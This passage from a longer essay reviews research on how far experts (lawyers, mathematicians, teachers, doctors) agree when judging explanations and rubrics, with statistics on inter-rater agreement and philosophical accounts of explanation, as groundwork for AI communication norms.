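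The method compares highlights word by word, so if both lawyers rely on the same fact but one highlights a clause and the other the whole paragraph, most of the paragraph counts as disagreement. The 0.24 therefore probably overstates how much the lawyers disagreed about which facts matter, and it isn't directly comparable with the figure of roughly 0.36 for physicians applying HealthBench criteria. The method can also hide disagreement because, as Xu and colleagues point out, two lawyers can highlight the same sentence for different reasons.

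### Why the lawyers differed

Xu and colleagues built a taxonomy of causes from earlier research and discussed it with the two lawyers. It divides the causes into those in the text and those in the person reading it:

| Where the cause lies | Cause | What it means for these cases |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Genuine ambiguity | The Convention's abstract wording supports several interpretations |
| The text | Flaws in how someone wrote it | The account of the facts is repetitive or confusing |
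| The text | Missing context | The lawyers don't know exactly what the applicant complained about |
| The reader | Noise | A lawyer is careless, or the software gets in the way |
| The reader | Subjectivity | Opinions, training and familiarity with the case differ |
| The reader | Change over time | A lawyer's judgement changes, or the case law does |

They then tested several of these causes using features they could measure:

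| Feature of the pair | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation missing from the Court's database | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Allegation under Article 6 (fair trial) | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| The Court's judges split on the case | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| The Court listed the case as a key case | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The first row needs some explanation. The Court's database often records only an applicant's main allegation, so any allegation missing from it is probably secondary. The researchers added the missing allegations by hand before the lawyers started, but didn't tell them which was the main one. The lawyers said the difference between main and secondary allegations strongly affected how they read a case.

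Article 6 creates a similar problem because its many parts cover unreasonable delay as well as biased courts, and the lawyers knew only that the applicant had relied on "Article 6". A lawyer thinking about delay will highlight the dates of hearings, which a lawyer thinking about bias may ignore.

Xu and colleagues conclude that this underspecified legal context was the main cause of the disagreement, which parallels the finding that physicians split more often when patient information is missing. Missing context produced the largest difference they measured, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. The averages imply that only about 15 of the 76 pairs involved an allegation missing from the database, and the mean kappa on the other 60 or so was only 0.28. Telling the lawyers which allegation was the main one might have raised agreement on the worst pairs while leaving the typical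 pair far from good agreement.

The cause of the gap is also less certain than its size suggests, because a facts section may contain less about a subsidiary allegation, giving the lawyers less to agree on. The Article 6 result is weaker still, because it has a p-value of 0.02, is one of seven tests, and uses pairs that are not independent when they come from the same case. Agreement was also somewhat lower in longer cases (a correlation of −0.27 with the number of paragraphs), which fits the lawyers' complaint that repetitive detail made the task harder.

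The third row is the only one with data from sitting judges. The two lawyers agreed more on cases that had divided the Court, though one would expect them to agree less. Xu and colleagues suggest that once-controversial legal questions had since become settled. This is possible, but the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the paper from 2023, so the law had little time to settle. Another explanation is that judges who split often agree on which facts are central but disagree about whether those facts amount to a violation.

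The lawyers' own predictions could have tested this idea, but the paper is inconsistent about them. Its discussion reports more overlap when the two lawyers predicted different outcomes, while its definition of the variable implies more overlap when they predicted the same one.

### A lawyer judges machine-extracted reasons

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) found in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* that lawyers had little tolerance for a machine that picks different passages than they do, even though lawyers' own highlights overlap little with each other's. The reason was mostly simpler than legal disagreement.

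They trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court found a violation, then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract rationales, which are passages from the case meant to account for the prediction. MaRC searches for a compact set of passages that preserves the prediction when everything else is hidden. ISR scores passages in several ways and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

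A legal expert also highlighted supporting facts by hand in ten cases, knowing that the Court had found a violation in each. A second expert reviewed all three sets of highlights for the ten cases, or 30 documents, without seeing the rest of the text. For each document, this expert decided whether the highlights supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. The ISR rationales failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the MaRC rationales in seven.

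Many of the extracted passages were unreadable. They included fragments such as "stated that, based" and dates cut in half, and the expert called one set "random words". The study therefore can't show whether the model relied on facts a lawyer would consider irrelevant or the techniques chopped up relevant ones. The expert had mostly chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages, which preserved the order of events.

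MaRC nevertheless scored well on automatic tests of faithfulness, with 0.61 and 0.78 out of 1. Passages that drive a model's prediction can apparently still be useless to a lawyer as an explanation.

The paper's title refers to "legal experts", but one person judged all 30 documents, so the main result doesn't measure how much lawyers disagree with each other. The study's preparation is more informative, because the four legal experts who wrote the guidelines needed four rounds and twelve pilot decisions to settle questions such as when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

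The experts then practised on individual passages, and a majority vote decided each final label. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for MaRC passages and 0.53 for ISR passages. The majority rejected more than 90% of the passages from both techniques, so, as with kappa, the lower alpha doesn't necessarily mean the experts disagreed often. Namazov and colleagues dropped these judgements from the main study because single passages conveyed so little.

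### Where lawyers agree

Lawyers agree much more when someone else has already decided what the explanation should cover. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), seven licensed Korean lawyers graded answers in which language models predicted and explained the outcomes of real cases. They worked in two groups that couldn't communicate, and agreement between the groups' scores, measured by alpha, was 0.87.

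The rubrics, called LEGIT, come from the courts' own judgments. A language model breaks each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, an insurer had refused to pay out after a death. It had to pay only if the death was an accident under the policy, which required a sudden, fortuitous and external event. Whether the event was external depended on whether the person had died from something like choking or from an existing medical condition. For each issue, the lawyers marked whether the model's answer addressed it and whether it reached the court's conclusion.

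This procedure removes disagreement about content, because the court's judgment determines which issues count. In the deposit case, a grader using a LEGIT rubric might check whether an answer discussed the tenant's photo and concluded that it wasn't enough. Two lawyers could easily agree on that, even if one thought the tenant mainly needed to hear who had to prove what.

Lee and colleagues also removed many of the cases on which lawyers might differ. They excluded criminal cases, where judges choose a sentence within a range, and filtered out civil judgments that mentioned damages or each side's share of fault. As far as the filters could ensure, the law determined the result in the remaining cases. Under the guidelines, the lawyers were to be lenient about whether an answer addressed an issue and to accept any legally equivalent argument. Nobody asked them whether the answer was a good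 explanation overall.

The scoring method also favours agreement. An answer can earn up to ten points, five for predicting the court's final order and five spread across the smaller issues. If a case has six smaller issues, a dispute about one changes the total by less than a point. The two groups of lawyers could therefore have disagreed fairly often about individual issues and still given similar totals.

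*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports an intermediate level of agreement. For this benchmark, 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 questions based on their work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Two experts graded responses from two AI models to 101 of the questions. Their kappa was 0.589, and their macro-F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the HealthBench physicians. The paper gives no separate figure for law, so lawyers alone may agree more or less.

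Here too, the rules for writing criteria favoured agreement. Each criterion had to state a single yes-or-no requirement, and most readers had to be able to agree on whether a response met it. A criterion such as "explains the risk in a way that a worried tenant can act on" would probably not qualify, although it may describe what the tenant needs most.

Akyürek and colleagues also had independent experts review the criteria, and the reviewers accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. But the reviewers might not have written the same criteria themselves, and the Chinese physicians' answers suggest that experts can accept many more criteria than they would write.

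Three of these studies, one of which pools lawyers with finance experts, line up according to how much the raters had to decide for themselves:

| Study | Who chose what matters | What the raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Each lawyer | Which words in the facts support the outcome | Kappa 0.24 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | The expert who wrote the rubric | Whether a response meets a yes-or-no criterion | Kappa 0.59 |
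| Lee and colleagues | The court | Whether an answer addresses an issue and matches the court's conclusion | Alpha 0.87 |

Narrowing the task can't explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different measures, legal systems and units of comparison. A fair test would have the same lawyers freely choose what an explanation should contain, then grade explanations against a shared rubric.

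### When lawyers draft rubrics separately

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, collected most of what such a test would need. Their benchmark contains 649 Chinese legal questions, some from members of the public and others in the style of the judicial examination. For each question, several legal experts independently drafted a rubric, and the project then merged the drafts into one. Comparing the drafts would have shown directly how far lawyers differ about what a good answer contains, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. (They do report a kappa of 0.589, the same as in the professional benchmark above, but theirs measures agreement between lawyers and an LLM judge.)

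The experts agreed on eight general standards before anyone drafted a rubric, and several of these are communication norms. An answer should use different vocabulary for a lawyer than for a layperson, request any missing key facts, state when the law is unsettled, and match its depth to the complexity of the question.

Lawyers can evidently agree on norms this general. Under the standard on depth, for example, one lawyer could give the tenant two sentences about the photo and another could give her a page on the burden of proof, if they judged the question's complexity differently.

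The finished rubrics contain little that would settle such a difference. About two-thirds of the 12,337 criteria concern legal accuracy or reasoning, and only 5% concern clarity and structure, the category that includes wording and technical depth. A developer who trained a model with these rubrics would mostly teach it law and give it much less guidance on how to explain the law.

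## Do mathematicians, teachers and other experts disagree in the same way?

Studies of mathematicians show more clearly than the legal studies how much experts' agreement depends on the question they are asked. Two studies that share an author asked mathematicians to judge proofs. One found widespread disagreement and the other very high agreement.

### Rating one proof

In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) showed 112 mathematicians a short proof that if points in a plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection meant to contain the most perfect proofs known.

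The mathematicians used a five-point scale to rate how accurately each of 20 adjectives described it. Sixteen of the adjectives measured four qualities: aesthetics ("ingenious", "striking"), intricacy ("dense", "difficult"), precision ("careful", "rigorous") and utility ("informative", "useful").

Scores varied widely on all four qualities. Although the proof came from a collection of supposedly perfect proofs, 60% of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics and 32% rated it above. Inglis and Aberdein then grouped mathematicians who gave similar ratings. One group of 51 found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and simple. Another 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and 36 gave it low scores on everything. Neither research area nor career stage reliably predicted which group a mathematician was in.

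Some of this may come from how people use a rating scale. A mathematician who almost never picks "very accurate" will end up in the third group without necessarily thinking less of the proof. That doesn't explain the second group, whose members gave high scores for one quality and low scores for the others. Because everyone rated the same single proof, nobody can tell from the data whether they would have ranked several proofs in the same order.

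The study is also weak evidence about explanations, because "explanatory" was not one of the 20 adjectives. Inglis and Aberdein relied on an earlier survey, in which mathematicians tended to call a proof explanatory if they found it useful, precise and not intricate, though the links were only moderate. Assuming the four qualities are independent, they account for about a third of the variation in "explanatory" ratings, so mathematicians could disagree about all four and still agree fairly well about which proofs are explanatory.

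### Comparing nine proofs

In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (2021), Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues used nine arguments for the simple proposition that if $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6 = 2x - 2$, then $x$ is 1 or 4. They showed 38 mathematicians at the University of Auckland and Rutgers University 20 random pairs of arguments each, and asked which argument in each pair was the better explanation.

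This is comparative judgement, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into a scale. It gives each argument $i$ a score $\beta_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i > j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

The model then finds the scores that best fit all 760 choices:

| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Factorisation in a short narrative | 1.52 |
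| Factorisation in one line | 1.23 |
| Substituting $y + 1$ for $x$ | 1.01 |
| Proof by contradiction | 0.78 |
| Proof of the contrapositive | 0.56 |
| Factorisation in two columns, with more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Picture of a cube reshaped into a box | −1.97 |
| Computer calculation of approximate solutions | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, Mejía Ramos and colleagues randomly split the mathematicians in half, built a scale from each half's choices, and correlated the two scales. Over 1,000 such splits, the average correlation was 0.947. The scales from Auckland, in New Zealand, and Rutgers, in the United States, correlated at 0.909.

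These mathematicians ranked the proof by contradiction far above the visual proof, whereas philosophers have often treated visual proofs as especially explanatory and proofs by contradiction as unexplanatory. One example of each can't settle which kind is generally more explanatory.

### The instruction that narrowed the question

Mejía Ramos and colleagues asked the mathematicians to choose "which argument best explains why the proposition holds" and told them not to focus on how a particular audience might receive it. They wanted judgements of what philosophers call ontic explanation, in which a proof explains a theorem because of something in the proof itself, whether or not anyone understands it. On an epistemic account, a proof explains a theorem to somebody, so the same proof can explain it to a professor but not to a student.

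AI communication norms are mostly about the epistemic kind. The emergency physician and the family doctor disagreed about the calf explanation because they expected different things to happen when the woman read it. Telling them to ignore the reader would have removed most of their disagreement, but it would also have removed the reason for asking them.

The mathematicians seem to have considered the reader to some extent. The narrative and two-column factorisations use the same mathematical argument, but the two-column version spells out more steps. Going by the two versions' scores, a mathematician would prefer the narrative about 85% of the time. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail would hinder anyone who had studied mathematics at university. They also suggest that the mathematicians may have pictured much the same student because the algebra is so elementary, and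 they expect less agreement about specialised proofs. Doctors explaining a swollen calf to the public have much more varied readers to imagine.

A related study is closer to the situation of an AI developer, because it included some of the people who receive the explanations. Ten mathematicians each wrote an explanation, and 16 mathematicians and 32 undergraduates compared the results in pairs, making 320 comparisons per group. Each group produced a reliable ranking, and the two rankings were largely consistent. That is some reassurance that experts' preferences needn't be far from students', at least when both know the subject's conventions. (Whether students learn more from the explanations they prefer is a separate matter.)

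Comparing pairs seems to change the result for beauty as well. In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023) used comparative judgement with British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates, and found agreement within and between the groups. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) had mathematicians compare 175 written answers to the question of what mathematicians mean by proof. The judges broadly agreed about which answers were good, although the literature contains many views on the question.

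### Groups agree more than individuals do

The correlation of 0.947 is between the combined choices of two groups. Each scale combines 19 people's choices, so individual differences mostly cancel out, and the figure isn't directly comparable to the much lower ones reported for doctors and lawyers.

Based on a rough estimate from the Bradley-Terry scores, two randomly chosen mathematicians shown the same random pair of arguments would choose the same one about 71% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41, close to the roughly 0.36 for physicians marking HealthBench criteria.

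Much of that agreement comes from the two least conventional arguments, the picture and the computer calculation. Two mathematicians would agree about 87% of the time on a pair that includes either of these, but about 59% of the time on a pair drawn from the other seven arguments. So mathematicians as a group have a stable ranking, but one mathematician's choice between two ordinary proofs is a poor predictor of another's.

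A developer could therefore get a dependable ranking of explanations from comparative judgement with a few dozen experts, even where the experts often disagree. Reporting the reliability of that ranking as the experts' level of agreement would be a mistake.

### Marking essays

The longest record of expert disagreement comes from schools. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to about 200 teachers. According to the review *What We Know About Grading*, the marks varied by 30 to 40 points out of 100, and the teachers also disagreed about how to rank the papers.

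Starch and Elliott expected mathematics teachers to be more consistent, but their marks varied even more. In a review of research on marking reliability, Meadows and Billington report one of Starch and Elliott's explanations, which was that some teachers took the script's untidiness into account and others ignored it. Those teachers may have agreed completely about the mathematics and disagreed about whether neatness counts. In a replication nearly a century after the first study, 73 teachers gave the same piece of student writing marks ranging from 50 to 96 out of 100.

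Ranges like these look wide partly because they depend on the two most extreme markers. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) gives a fuller picture. In that study, 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, sorted 300 essays by college freshmen into nine grades, and were deliberately given no common standard. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31.

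More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest included substantial agreement about which essays were better, and five "schools of thought" with different grading standards. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had found a similar pattern among 20 readers of 38 essays, but warned that their three weaker schools might be due to chance.

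The core of agreement matters more than the 0.31 suggests. If two individual readers correlate at $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the correlation between the average grades of two groups of $k$ readers:

$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

With $r = 0.31$ and $k = 19$, the result is about 0.90. Diederich and colleagues called their findings disturbing, while Mejía Ramos and colleagues called theirs an extremely high level of agreement. On the same measure, however, the two studies give 0.90 and 0.947. Applying the formula in reverse to the mathematicians' result gives a correlation of roughly 0.5 between individuals. The mathematicians agreed more than the essay readers, but by much less than comparing 0.31 with 0.947 suggests.

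Averaging marks from several graders doesn't always make them reliable. In a recent study of programming assignments, agreement between graders (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for readability, elegance and documentation. The researchers also included one assignment twice, and of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same grades both times. With agreement this low, even a large panel produces a fairly noisy ranking, partly because individual graders are inconsistent.

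### Teaching has no agreed best practice

A proof has a fixed text and theorem, but what a teacher should say next depends on what the student just got wrong. A team at Google looked for established principles of good teaching to train an AI tutor on and didn't find a usable set. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*.

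Research on teaching is scattered across disciplines that recommend different things. One earlier synthesis drew 30 instructional principles from only nine sources. The evidence behind many principles is inconclusive, and most of it comes from small, similar groups of students in a few rich countries, learning one subject at one level. Teachers also have to choose how to apply the principles, such as how many worked examples to give per question, and can combine them in so many ways that nobody could test them all. Jurenka and colleagues add that several teaching moves may be equally good in the same situation. If so, two teachers can prefer different explanations without either being wrong.

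The team wrote its own rubric with teachers' help, and two of the criteria conflicted. A tutor should not give away answers too quickly, but it also should not ask so many questions that it withholds information unproductively. Earlier versions of the tutor asked too many questions and frustrated users. When the team corrected this, the tutor's rating for not giving away answers went down.

Agreement among the teachers who rated the tutor's messages depended heavily on the criterion. At least three raters judged each message that counted. For each of nine behaviours, they decided whether the situation called for it and whether the tutor had shown it. These are some of the alphas for the trained tutor:

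| Behaviour | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Keeps the student actively participating | 0.66 |
| Explains concepts clearly | 0.66 |
| Points out the student's successes | 0.43 |
| Guides the student to an answer in steps | 0.32 |
| Inspires interest or curiosity | 0.07 |
| Monitors the student's motivation | 0.02 |

Across all nine behaviours, alpha was 0.36. It was 0.33 for the ordinary Gemini model used as a comparison, and the order of the criteria was similar. Teachers agreed more on whether concepts were explained clearly than on most other criteria, which is encouraging for anyone writing norms about explanations. The values near zero for motivation may exaggerate the disagreement if almost every message got the same mark. They may also reflect how hard it is to tell from a chat transcript whether a student is motivated.

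Google's later LearnLM models left the choice of teaching style to teachers and developers instead of settling it centrally.

### How much of a preference can anyone write down?

If experts as a group have a stable preference, a developer might hope to write it down as criteria. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues measured how far this is possible across 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks. They used choices people had already made in their work or leisure, such as which answers they accepted on a mathematics forum, which papers a conference chose, and which stories readers upvoted.

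For each task they built two models to predict the choices. The first saw only scores on written criteria, which a language model had applied to each text, and the results of simple automatic checks. The second also saw the text itself, so it could learn patterns that no criterion described. They scored both models by AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a chosen text above one that people passed over (0.5 is guessing). The share of the preference that criteria can express is then:

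$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on a forum for short fiction, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, one of the lower results. For whole fields, the share was at least 85% in mathematics, code, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Humour was near the top of that second group, so people can apparently explain what makes a joke funny better than what makes a paper good. Single tasks vary more than the field averages. In mathematics, the share ranged from 74% to 92%.

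Spangher and colleagues searched for more criteria, estimated how much undiscovered ones could add, reworded the criteria and tried stronger judges, but a gap remained. The 85% figure is a share of what the full model could predict, which is the preference people have in common. It leaves out individual taste and noise, so it can't show that a rubric would capture 85% of one mathematician's judgement, or that mathematicians agree.

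The choices studied were also between human-written texts, not AI explanations. The closest match is probably the mathematics forum, where the asker can accept one of the answers. Automatic correctness checks predicted which answer was accepted little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.55 at most). Written criteria reached about 0.65, and the strongest were whether the answer justified every step and whether the argument was brief and clear. People asking for help seem to choose among answers largely by how well they explain, though the automatic checks may have been poor at detecting correct mathematics.

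### What gets lost when written criteria take over

Spangher and colleagues also tested a model that selected texts by written criteria alone. In 13 of 16 tasks, it matched people's choices less often than the full model did. The difference was about 7 percentage points on the mathematics forum and 17 for predicting which papers other researchers would cite.

They then generated new responses with language models and ranked them with both the full model and the criteria model. The full model's top-ranked response was on average around the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked response was only around the 60th percentile of the full model's. Choosing by the criteria model therefore did worse on the unwritten preferences than choosing by the full model did on the written criteria.

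For a prompt about a necromancer, for example, the criteria model rated a scene between a master and an apprentice higher, which was half dialogue and had perfect marks for escalation and payoff, while the full model rated a quiet first-person account with no dialogue higher.

Some of this asymmetry follows from the design, because the full model already had the criteria scores as one of its inputs. No people judged the new responses, and Spangher and colleagues didn't train a model on either ranking. The result suggests that training on rubrics could push explanations away from qualities experts like but haven't named, but it doesn't show how far.

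More detailed rules may not reduce this disagreement. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Having the inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Agreeing on the better explanation for different reasons

Experts can share a preference and still give different accounts of it. Sa's doctoral thesis, which includes the research on beauty, reports that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about the criteria for beauty. Similarly, in research on essay marking, English teachers could consistently sort papers by quality after a quick read, but researchers struggled to identify which qualities the teachers were responding to.

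There is less evidence of this for explanations than for beauty or essays, because Mejía Ramos and colleagues didn't ask the mathematicians for their reasons. But developers could easily miss it in the kind of data they collect. Suppose a new version of the calf explanation states how likely a clot is, and both doctors prefer it to the old one. The emergency physician likes the number because it is high enough to persuade the woman to leave the house. The family doctor likes it because it shows the woman that a clot is not the only possibility. Their votes are identical, but if the developer asks each for a criterion based on that preference, the emergency physician may write "conveys the urgency" and the family doctor "avoids alarming the patient".

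## Why do experts disagree, and how can the causes be told apart?

When two experts disagree about an explanation, the data show one approval and one rejection, whatever the reason. The reason determines what a developer can do about the disagreement. Someone can add a fact that the case left out, but if the experts value different things, more facts won't help and someone has to choose between their views.

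### Five causes

Missing context is the easiest cause to fix. Suppose a parent asks an AI model how much paracetamol to give a feverish child without mentioning the child's age. One pharmacist pictures a six-year-old and approves an explanation of how the dose depends on weight. Another pictures a six-week-old, who should see a doctor that day, and rejects the same explanation. The HealthBench physicians disagreed more where facts were missing, as did the two lawyers who annotated RAVE.

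Experts who have all the facts may still assume different readers or purposes. One doctor might imagine the woman with the swollen calf reading the explanation at home, while another imagines her showing it to a nurse at the hospital. The nurse already knows that clots can travel to the lungs but wants to know when the swelling started. Mejía Ramos and colleagues point to research on the "expertise-reversal effect", in which guidance that suits beginners hinders people who know the subject.

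Experts who picture the same reader can still disagree because their values differ. The family doctor wants three sentences, and the emergency physician wants every likely cause and warning sign. They may disagree partly about facts, such as whether the woman would read a long answer to the end, which a trial could settle. But if the emergency physician learned that some readers give up halfway and still wanted the full list because the other readers are entitled to it, the disagreement would be about values.

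Experts may also have different thresholds for "good enough". Two teachers could agree that an explanation of fractions is clear but thin, and only one of them would pass it. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) includes ratings of 24 counselling sessions by the same four experts. Pairs of experts gave a session the same mark 47% of the time and were within one point of each other 97% of the time. With a pass mark in the middle of the scale, many of those one-point gaps would become disagreements about whether a session passed. But different thresholds can't explain all of the disagreement, because the correlation between two experts' rankings averaged only 0.56. Experts who differed only in their thresholds would have ranked the sessions much more alike.

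Finally, the same expert may judge the same explanation differently at different times. A doctor might approve the calf explanation on Monday morning and reject it on Friday at the end of a night shift. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar study of surgeons. In 12 of its 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the surgeons reversed their earlier opinion. Both studies tested decisions about diagnosis or surgery, so judgements of explanations could be more or less consistent.

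### Experts may be answering different questions

Philosophers of science have a precise account of how the assumed reader and purpose can change what counts as a good explanation. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the words of the question don't fully determine what is being asked. The context has to supply three things:

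$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

Here $P_k$ is the topic, the fact to be explained. $X$ is the contrast class, the set of alternatives to that fact that the asker has in mind. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the asker wants.

For example, someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he didn't eat a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else may want to know why he didn't refuse, which calls for an account of his motives. The relevance relation can vary too. Someone who asks why blood circulates can be told the cause, which is that the heart pumps it, or the function, which is to bring oxygen to the tissues, and both answers are true.

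The two doctors' disagreement about the calf explanation fits this account well. The emergency physician may be answering "Why scan today rather than next week?" (a clot can travel to the lungs), while the family doctor may be answering "Why scan rather than treat straight away?" (the cause may be a strained muscle).

One of van Fraassen's tests for an answer is how much it favours the topic over the alternatives. The possibility of a strained muscle favours a scan over immediate treatment. But it does nothing to favour a scan today over one next week, and if anything it does the opposite. So the emergency physician has a good reason to leave it out, given the question the physician has in mind. (Van Fraassen was writing about explanations of facts, so applying the theory to medical advice stretches it a little.)

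### Accounts that don't depend on the reader

Many philosophers have wanted a theory in which an explanation's worth doesn't depend on who is reading it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, these traditional theories count an explanation as correct if it is true and stands in the right relationship to the fact it explains, for instance by logically implying it. Whether a particular audience understands the explanation doesn't affect its correctness.

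Steiner's 1978 account of mathematical proofs, which Mejía Ramos and colleagues summarise, holds that a proof is explanatory if it visibly depends on a property that sets the object apart from others of its kind, so that a reader could see how the result changes with a different object. One example is the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. If it were a fraction $a/b$, then $a^2$ would equal $2b^2$. But a square always has an even number of 2s among its prime factors, so $a^2$ has an even number and $2b^2$ an odd number, and they can't be equal. If we replace 2 with 4, the argument fails, as it should, because the square root of 4 is a whole number. On Steiner's account, the proof explains the theorem even if the reader didn't follow the step about prime factors.

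The two sides partly agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional theories can readily allow people's interests to determine which fact needs explaining, and against which alternatives. The dispute is over whether, once the question is fully specified, those interests still affect whether an answer explains the fact. On traditional theories they don't, while van Fraassen seems to hold that they do. On either view, the two doctors could both be right if nobody has told them which question to answer, so a developer should specify the question before concluding that one of them is wrong.

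### Can almost anything count as an explanation?

The best-known objection to van Fraassen's theory is that it places no limits on the relevance relation. Kitcher and Salmon argued in 1987 that, without such limits, "almost anything can explain almost anything". In their example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If the relevance relation is the influence of the stars, a true description of where the planets were that day would count as an explanation.

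Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this objection misreads van Fraassen's theory. Van Fraassen wrote that accepted science first limits which factors can be relevant and context then selects among them, so astrology is ruled out at the first stage. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

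Kitcher and Salmon anticipated this kind of reply. They argued that if van Fraassen limits relevance, he must accept that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can decide what is objectively relevant only through the theories they accept. Kitcher and Salmon themselves reject the astrological explanation by appealing to twentieth-century science.

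This seems to me the kind of reply that works against astrology and gives little help with harder cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that van Fraassen's theory offers no guidance when scientists accept a model but disagree about whether it explains something. The two doctors are in a similar position, because accepted medicine rules out a horoscope as an explanation but supports both the sentence about the lungs and the one about the strained muscle.

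### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The philosophical account doesn't show how much each cause contributes. To estimate this, researchers can use the distinctions in *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), which studies unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how they react to particular cases. Part of pattern noise is stable, meaning that a person reacts to a case the same way every time. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness.

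Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the relationship between level and pattern noise, and pattern noise divides in the same way:

$$\text{system}^2 = \text{level}^2 + \text{pattern}^2, \qquad \text{pattern}^2 = \text{stable}^2 + \text{occasion}^2$$

System noise is the total of level noise and pattern noise. The terms are squared because each one is a standard deviation, and only variances can be added. If level noise is 3 points and pattern noise is 4, system noise is 5, and making every expert equally strict would only reduce it to 4.

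To separate the components, every expert has to rate every explanation, which is called a crossed design. Suppose the two doctors rate three versions of the calf explanation out of 10:

| | Short | Medium | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Family doctor | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The family doctor's average is two points higher, which is a difference in level. After subtracting each doctor's average, the emergency physician's marks are −1, 0 and +1, and the family doctor's are +1, 0 and −1. The three versions have the same average across the doctors, so these remaining differences are all pattern noise. The emergency physician favours the long version, and the family doctor favours the short one.

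One round of ratings can't show whether those preferences are stable. The doctors have to rate the same versions again, ideally some weeks later. In general, the mark that expert $j$ gives explanation $i$ on occasion $k$ is:

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how good the experts jointly think the explanation is, $b_j$ is the expert's leniency, $c_{ij}$ is the expert's stable reaction to that explanation, and $e_{ijk}$ is whatever changes between occasions. Without repeat ratings, no analysis can separate $c_{ij}$ from $e_{ijk}$, because they always appear together.

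A single case reveals even less about why experts disagree. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes a 2025 study by Uhl and Pickett of several hundred judges who sentenced the same offender in a Polish judicial exam. Of these judges, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% prison and 5% a fine. Two judges picked at random would choose different kinds of sentence about 60% of the time. But a judge who chose prison might be harsh in general, harsh about this kind of crime, or tired after six hours.

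The types of noise don't match the five causes one to one. A high threshold produces level noise if the expert applies it to everything. Different values usually produce stable pattern noise. An assumed reader can produce either kind of pattern noise, depending on whether the expert imagines the same reader every time.

The word "noise" also suggests that the variation is a fault. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) cautions that disagreement doesn't in itself mean a system has failed. It separates judges' severity from the weight they give to different attributes of a paper. Differences in these weights count as pattern noise, but they may reflect values that a developer would want to know about.

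### A diagnostic procedure

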